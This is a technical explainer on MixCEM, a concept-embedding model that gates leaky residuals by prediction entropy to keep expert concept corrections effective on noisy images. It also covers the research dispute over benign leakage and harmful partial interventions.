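MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, tries to do this by splitting each of the CEM's vectors into two parts. One part is a global vector. Every concept has an active one, $\bar{\mathbf c}_i^{+}$, and an inactive one, $\bar{\mathbf c}_i^{-}$. MixCEM learns them during training, and afterwards they are the same for every photograph. The other part is a residual vector, which the model computes from the photograph's features $\psi(x)$ with a linear layer:

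$$r_i^{\pm}(x) = \mathbf R_i^{\pm}\,\psi(x) + \mathbf b_i^{\pm}.$$

The sign $\pm$ means there is one such equation for the active vector and one for the inactive vector. On a conference poster, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues label the global part "non-leaky" and the residual part "leaky". In their paper, they compare the global vectors to prior beliefs about what a concept implies, and the residuals to evidence that updates those beliefs for a particular image.

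MixCEM adds each residual to its global vector and computes the concept probability $\hat p_i$ from the two sums. The residuals enter at full strength here, so noise can still spoil the concept predictions. The protection comes afterwards, when the model builds the vectors for the label predictor. At that point it shrinks the residual according to how uncertain the concept prediction is:

$$\mathbf c_i^{\pm} = \bar{\mathbf c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

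$H$ is the entropy of the prediction. It is 0 when the model is certain that the concept is present or absent, and 1 when the probability is 0.5. The factor $1-H(\hat p_i)$ acts as a separate gate for each concept. At a probability of 0.95, the entropy is about 0.29, so the gate keeps 71% of the residual. At 0.8 it keeps 28%. At 0.6 the entropy is about 0.97 and the gate keeps only 3%, so it is nearly closed well before the probability falls to 0.5.

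One entry of the vectors for "large" shows the effect, again with invented numbers. This entry is 1.0 in the global active vector and −1.0 in the global inactive vector. On a clear photograph of a raven, the model gives "large" a probability of 0.95 and the active residual is 0.5, so the active entry becomes 1.0 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 1.36. On a grainy copy, the probability falls to 0.6, and the noise pushes the active residual to 4.0 and the inactive one to −2.0. Without a gate, the active entry would be 5.0, far from any value the label predictor received in training. With the gate, the active entry is about 1.12 and the inactive entry is about −1.06.

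MixCEM then mixes the two gated vectors with the CEM's formula, weighting the active one by $\hat p_i$. For the grainy photograph, this gives 0.6 × 1.12 − 0.4 × 1.06, or about 0.25. The model joins the mixed vectors for all concepts into a bottleneck, and a linear layer predicts the label.

The gate is only as good as the probabilities that control it. If a network reports 0.95 for predictions that are right 80% of the time, too much of the residual gets through. After training, the researchers therefore adjust the probabilities by Platt scaling. They convert each $\hat p_i$ to its log-odds $z_i$ and replace it with

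$$\sigma(a_i z_i + b_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. They fit the numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ to a separate set of validation photographs and leave the rest of the model unchanged. With $a_i = 0.5$ and $b_i = 0$, for example, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and the gate keeps 31% of the residual instead of 71%.

### Training the fixed part to be enough

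Closing the gate is useful only if the label predictor can manage with the global vectors. Ordinary training would not ensure this, because on familiar photographs the model could put most of the useful information in the residuals and leave the global vectors nearly empty. MixCEM's training loss has an extra term to prevent that:

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(g(x))\big) + \lambda_c\,\mathrm{BCE}(\mathbf c, \hat{\mathbf p}) + \lambda_p\,L_{\text{task}}\big(y, f(\bar{\mathbf c})\big).$$

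The first two terms are the label error and the concept error, as in joint training of a plain CBM. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions. The third term, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the prior error, is the label error on a bottleneck $\bar{\mathbf c}$. For each concept, this bottleneck contains the global vector that matches the concept's true value, without the residual.

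The label predictor would receive this special bottleneck if a photograph were so noisy that every gate closed and an expert then corrected every concept. The third term therefore trains the model for the situation in which a CEM fails. In most experiments the researchers gave this term the same weight as the ordinary label error ($\lambda_p = 1$). When they made the weight small, corrections became less effective on both clear and noisy photographs. They also derived the loss from a probabilistic model of how images, concepts and labels are related. The derivation assumes that the global vectors are roughly independent of the individual image and that the two parts contribute additively.

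Two random procedures during training make MixCEM more tolerant of corrections and missing residuals. It keeps the CEM's random interventions, which have a 25% chance of replacing each predicted probability with the true value. It also sets residuals to zero at random, so the label predictor cannot depend on any one of them. The researchers chose the probability of zeroing separately for each dataset: 10% for the bird dataset with 22 concepts, 50% for the one with 112, and 90% for a dataset of faces.

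MixCEM still drops residuals at random after training. For each photograph, it builds 50 bottlenecks, each with a different random selection of residuals set to zero, and averages the 50 label predictions, so results can vary slightly between runs.

### Correcting a concept in MixCEM

When the birdwatcher says that the bird in the grainy photograph is large, MixCEM sets $\hat p_i$ to 1 in the mixing formula, so the mixed vector becomes the active vector $\mathbf c_i^{+}$. The example entry changes from 0.25 to 1.12, which is close to the fixed value of 1.0, so the correction has nearly the same effect as writing a constant in a plain CBM. On the clear photograph, the same correction gives 1.36 and preserves most of the extra information, as in a CEM.

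This works because the expert's value enters only the mixing step. The paper describes the correction as a change made when computing the mixed vector, after the gate has acted on the model's original probability of 0.6. If the model also recalculated the gate with the expert's value, the entropy of a probability of 1 would be 0, so the gate would open fully and the entry would jump to 5.0. The correction would then let in all the corrupted information that the gate had kept out, even though the birdwatcher's certainty about the bird's size does not make the network's features more reliable.

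Keeping the original uncertainty has a drawback on familiar images. If a branch hides part of a raven in an otherwise clear photograph, the model may be uncertain about the bird's size. The gate for "large" then closes and stays closed even after the birdwatcher supplies the answer, blocking a residual that may have contained useful information. Other concepts with open gates can make up for some of the loss.

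The design depends on concept predictions becoming uncertain when an image is unfamiliar. This was mostly true for noisy bird photographs, but the poster's examples of OOD inputs include a chicken in flight as well as a noisy X-ray, and a sharp photograph of an odd scene may well produce confident predictions, some of them wrong. If the model gives "large" a probability of 0.05 when the bird is in fact large, the entropy is the same as at 0.95, and the gate keeps 71% of the residual. With the residual of 4.0 from the grainy photograph, the entry after an expert corrects the concept would be about 3.85 instead of 1.12, so most of the poisoning would remain.

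The rest of the design offers limited protection in this case. Platt scaling learns from validation photographs that resemble the training data, so it can correct overconfidence on familiar images but may not on unfamiliar ones. The prior error makes the global vectors informative but does not limit the size of a residual. Random dropping sometimes removes harmful residuals, but at the 10% setting for the 22-concept bird data, each residual stays in about 45 of the 50 bottlenecks that the model averages.

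## What the tests of MixCEM showed, and the dispute over leakage since

### Images, concepts and simulated experts

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested MixCEM on four image datasets. They used CUB, which contains birds, and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), each with both its full and its short list of concepts. In CelebA, a set of face images, eight attributes define the classes, but the models received labels for only six. The fourth dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small pictures in ten classes, such as cars and cats. The researchers trained each model three times from different random starting points. One of the strongest competing models was IntCEM, a CEM with an extra training loss that makes it respond better to corrections.

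The tests used a program in place of human experts. As in earlier work, it chose concepts at random and replaced the model's predictions for them with the dataset's labels. These labels sometimes include information a person could not see in the image. In AwA2, every animal of a species has the same concept values, and the concepts include "fierce" and "solitary". Someone looking at a noisy photograph might make out stripes, but could only know that the animal lives alone by recognising its species, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

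The labels for the 143 concepts used with CIFAR-10 came from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, rather than from people. A "correction" on this dataset therefore replaces the model's prediction with CLIP's label.

### Accuracy on familiar images

On ordinary test images, before any corrections, the models gave the right label for these percentages of images:

| Task | Ordinary network | Plain CBM | CEM | MixCEM |
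|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 71.2 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 71.4 | 56.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 89.2 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 89.3 | 76.3 | 90.1 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| CelebA | 25.4 | 24.2 | 34.9 | 35.6 |

MixCEM lost little accuracy with shorter concept lists, so it largely meets the completeness-agnosticism requirement. It was slightly less accurate than the CEM on the animals and objects.

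MixCEM's concept predictions were also slightly worse on most tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured these by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with a concept above a random image without it. On CUB with all 112 concepts, MixCEM scored 88.0%, the CEM 89.6% and the hybrid CBM 94.5%. Worse concept predictions matter more for MixCEM than for the other models, because its gates depend on them.

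When the simulated expert corrected concepts on familiar images, MixCEM did at least as well as IntCEM. It also trained faster than IntCEM, taking 60 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 data instead of 94, though the plain CEM took 32.

### Corrections on noisy images

The main test of leakage poisoning used the same salt-and-pepper noise that had made the CEM fail. On the noisy animal photographs with nine concepts, MixCEM classified 16.7% of the animals correctly before any corrections, no better than the CEM's 17.4%. Its accuracy rose to 45.4% after the expert had corrected 40% of the concept groups, 72.4% after 80%, and 83.7% after all of them. A plain CBM reaches at most 69.6% on this task because its corrected predictions depend only on the nine concepts. MixCEM must therefore also have got useful information from the noisy photographs.

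Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over the CEM and 41% over IntCEM on this task. These are probably percentage points, because a relative gain of 48% would put the fully corrected CEM at about 57% with nine concepts, well above the 44.8% it reached with all 85.

Even with every concept corrected, MixCEM was about 14 points less accurate on noisy photographs than on clear ones, where it reached 98.0%. The researchers list this gap as a limitation and suggest that future models could better preserve information about the missing concepts. The slow rise in accuracy is also a practical limitation, because an expert who corrects fewer than half of the concept groups still gets the wrong answer most of the time.

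Bounded intervenability requires a model to be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. MixCEM stayed near or above this minimum on most tasks, but fell below it on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA. The researchers blame unreliable concept labels, which came from CLIP for CIFAR-10 and from subjective human judgements for CelebA. If they are right, MixCEM needs reliable concept labels as well as an expert who makes helpful corrections.

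Without corrections, MixCEM had an advantage only when the noise was fairly light. On the bird task with 22 concepts, at 5% noise, it identified 29.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. When the noise affected more than 10% of the colour values, MixCEM was about as accurate as the other models without corrections, but it still gained more from corrections than they did.

### Blur, new digits and new backgrounds

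The researchers also blurred, rotated, rescaled and downsampled the bird and animal photographs. MixCEM again gained more from corrections than the other models. When images were reduced to a quarter of their size and all concepts were corrected, it led the CEM and IntCEM by up to 20 percentage points.

In another test, each input contained 11 handwritten digits, and the models had to say whether their sum exceeded a quarter of the largest possible total. The concepts identified only five of the digits. At test time, the researchers replaced the handwritten digits with photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's ROC-AUC for the label was about 31 points above the CEM's, 7 above IntCEM's and 3 above that of the probabilistic CBM, which replaces a corrected concept with a fixed vector. The 31-point lead is a poor measure of MixCEM's strength because the researchers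 could not get the CEM to work well on this task. The 3-point lead over the probabilistic CBM suggests that fixed vectors provide most of the protection against the shift in this test.

MixCEM had mixed results on TravelingBirds, where each species appears against a different kind of background at test time. With the 22-concept list, MixCEM was the most accurate model before and after corrections, and its lead over IntCEM exceeded 10 points once the expert had corrected every concept. But with all 112 concepts and no corrections, the probabilistic, plain and hybrid CBMs all did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds.

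Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that models with fixed concept representations are less able to use the background as a clue. This explanation fits the plain and probabilistic CBMs, but not the hybrid CBM, whose extra neurons can carry information about anything in the image. Another possible reason is that MixCEM still predicts the bird's concepts with high confidence when only the background is new, so its gates stay open.

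### Which parts of MixCEM matter

To find out which parts of the design were responsible, the researchers changed five training settings one at a time. Most tests used the bird dataset with 22 concepts. The prior error, which trains the fixed vectors to be enough on their own, had a clear effect. Corrections still worked when the researchers removed the penalty for wrong concept predictions, as long as they kept the prior error. Randomly dropping residuals made little difference on the bird dataset, though it helped on CelebA.

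None of these tests removed the entropy gate, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from it. The best evidence is indirect and comes from Platt scaling, which adjusts the probabilities that control the gate. Platt scaling improved results on noisy images for the short bird and animal lists but worsened results on CelebA, and MixCEM responded well to corrections without the scaling. The fixed vectors and their training may therefore account for much of the gain, and the gate for a smaller part.

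The approach also assumes that the expert can still recognise the concepts. If an image is too damaged for a person to judge the bird's size, nobody can correct that concept, and the researchers acknowledge that MixCEM may then not fully block the poisoning.

### The case against leakage

MixCEM controls leakage instead of removing it, but most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect. They argue that it makes corrections unpredictable, because changing a concept's representation may also change other information stored in it. They also argue that it makes explanations incomplete, because a person who reads the concept values doesn't see everything that influenced the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* takes this position.

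Parisini, Banerji and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed two scores, one for task leakage and one for inter-concept leakage. They found that these scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and are more robust and reliable than earlier measures.

The results on familiar images vary more than the general argument suggests. CEMs leak and still respond well to corrections. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested CBMs that pass on unbounded concept scores instead of probabilities, and with the short concept lists, these models became less accurate as the expert corrected more concepts.

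### The defence of "benign leakage"

In the 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the goal should be to control leakage. If the concepts are incomplete, a model that leaks nothing cannot be accurate. It also cannot fully explain the label, because part of the explanation lies in concepts that nobody annotated. In this situation, a leaky model gives the same partial explanation but predicts better.

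The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Suppose that each concept representation $\hat C_i$ consists of a part $\bar C_i$, which a correction changes, and a residual part $R_i$, which it leaves alone. Let $R$ stand for all the residuals together. The conditions are

$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

$$\text{localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}),$$

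where the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. In a bird model that has labels for colours but not for size, sufficiency means that the residuals contain what the image reveals about size. Localisation means that the useful information about wing colour is in the part that a correction changes. If the residuals held a second copy of the wing colour, correcting the concept would leave the wrong copy in place.

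To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes adding the label error after correcting every concept to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big].$$

If localisation holds, the label predictor then receives the true concepts $C$ and the residuals $R$. With cross-entropy as the label error, the smallest loss that an ideal label predictor can achieve is

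$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label. Training cannot change $H(Y\mid C)$, which depends only on the data. It can reduce the loss only by increasing $I(Y;R\mid C)$, the information that the residuals add. MixCEM's prior error is a stricter relative of this loss, because it leaves out the residuals altogether.

The derivation assumes localisation, so it does not explain how localisation arises. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value is simpler than storing a second copy of the concept elsewhere. One experiment supports this hypothesis. An ordinary network trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ but no penalty for wrong concepts still learned to match 22 chosen neurons to the 22 bird concepts, with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%.

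The main example is the hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled neurons, which was far more accurate on the 22-concept bird data than an independently trained CBM. Their ROC-AUCs for concept prediction were almost equal, at 93.7% and 93.9%. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models use the concepts. Both have linear label predictors, which give each neuron a weight for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for a species belonged to the same concepts in both models. Two independently trained CBMs with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid CBM trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

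This is good evidence that the loss makes a leaky model use the annotated concepts similarly to one that barely leaks. It does not measure the combined influence of the 500 other neurons, whose individually small weights could add up to a large total. These neurons must have a considerable effect, because the two models differ in accuracy by almost 26 points.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the safety arguments against leakage, including leakage poisoning, as legitimate concerns, but treats reliance on misleading clues as a general problem of neural networks. The paper's defence therefore does not cover unfamiliar images. Both conditions describe one data distribution, so a model could satisfy them on clear photographs and fail on noisy ones. The new loss does not obviously solve the hybrid CBM's problem with noisy bird images in the 2025 tests, because training uses familiar photographs and a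 correction still leaves the extra neurons unchanged.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

In October 2026, researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Espinosa Zarlenga and Banerji, published a joint reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026). They asked whether the two conditions guarantee that a correction helps.

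They call a set of corrections $S$ harmful if it raises the model's average label error:

$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing>0,$$

where $\mathcal R_S$ is the average error after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ is the average error with no corrections. They then proved that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

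Their proof uses a small artificial model. A known concept $C$ and a missing concept $U$ are each 0 or 1, and the label is $Y=C+bU$, with $b>1$. The model's estimate of $C$, written $\hat C$, is occasionally wrong. Its residual $Z$ encodes whether $\hat C$ and $U$ differ, rather than $U$ itself. The label predictor recovers $U$ by comparing $Z$ with $\hat C$.

With $b=10$, $C=1$ and $U=0$, the right answer is 1. If the model wrongly predicts $\hat C=0$, then $Z=0$ because $\hat C$ equals $U$. The label predictor correctly infers that $U=0$ and predicts 0, an error of 1. If an expert then corrects the concept to 1, $Z$ stays at 0, so the label predictor can no longer recover the missing concept $U$ correctly. It still treats $Z=0$ as meaning that the two concepts are equal, so it infers that $U=1$ and predicts 11, an error of 10.

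The theorem shows that the two conditions are not sufficient, which the position paper had partly acknowledged by saying that the label predictor also matters. Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise this artificial model, because that loss measures the error after every concept has been corrected. The experiments challenge the defence more seriously, because they include models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ and test what happens when an expert corrects only some of the concepts.

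Verghese and colleagues chose 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and trained three hybrid CBMs on each. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average label error, whereas full correction had increased the error without it. Still, 91.2% of the orders included at least one harmful stage. Harm was more common when the 50 concepts left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

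To reduce it, they added a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the label error for one image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Training chooses $S$ and $i$ at random. Together with $L_{\text{int}}$, this loss cut the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, while accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%.

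The percentages make the harm look larger than it was, because an order counts as harmful if the average error rises at any stage, however slightly. With $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, the worst increase averaged 0.0054, compared with an increase of 0.0198 after full correction in the models trained without either loss. The additional loss reduced the worst increase to 0.0004. But these are averages over many birds, so a correction that is harmless on average can still make a right answer wrong for a particular bird.

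Verghese and colleagues attribute the harm to a distribution shift inside the model. A correction changes the concept value but not the residual, which can create a combination that the label predictor never received in training. Here the correction creates the mismatch on an ordinary photograph, whereas in leakage poisoning an unfamiliar photograph produces an unfamiliar residual.

They tested hybrid CBMs on unaltered photographs, so their results do not show how often MixCEM has this problem or whether noise makes it worse. MixCEM's published results do not rule out the problem, because they are averages over random choices of concepts, which could hide orders in which accuracy falls before it rises. Real experts may also not follow the random orders used in both studies, since they would probably start with the concepts they consider most relevant.
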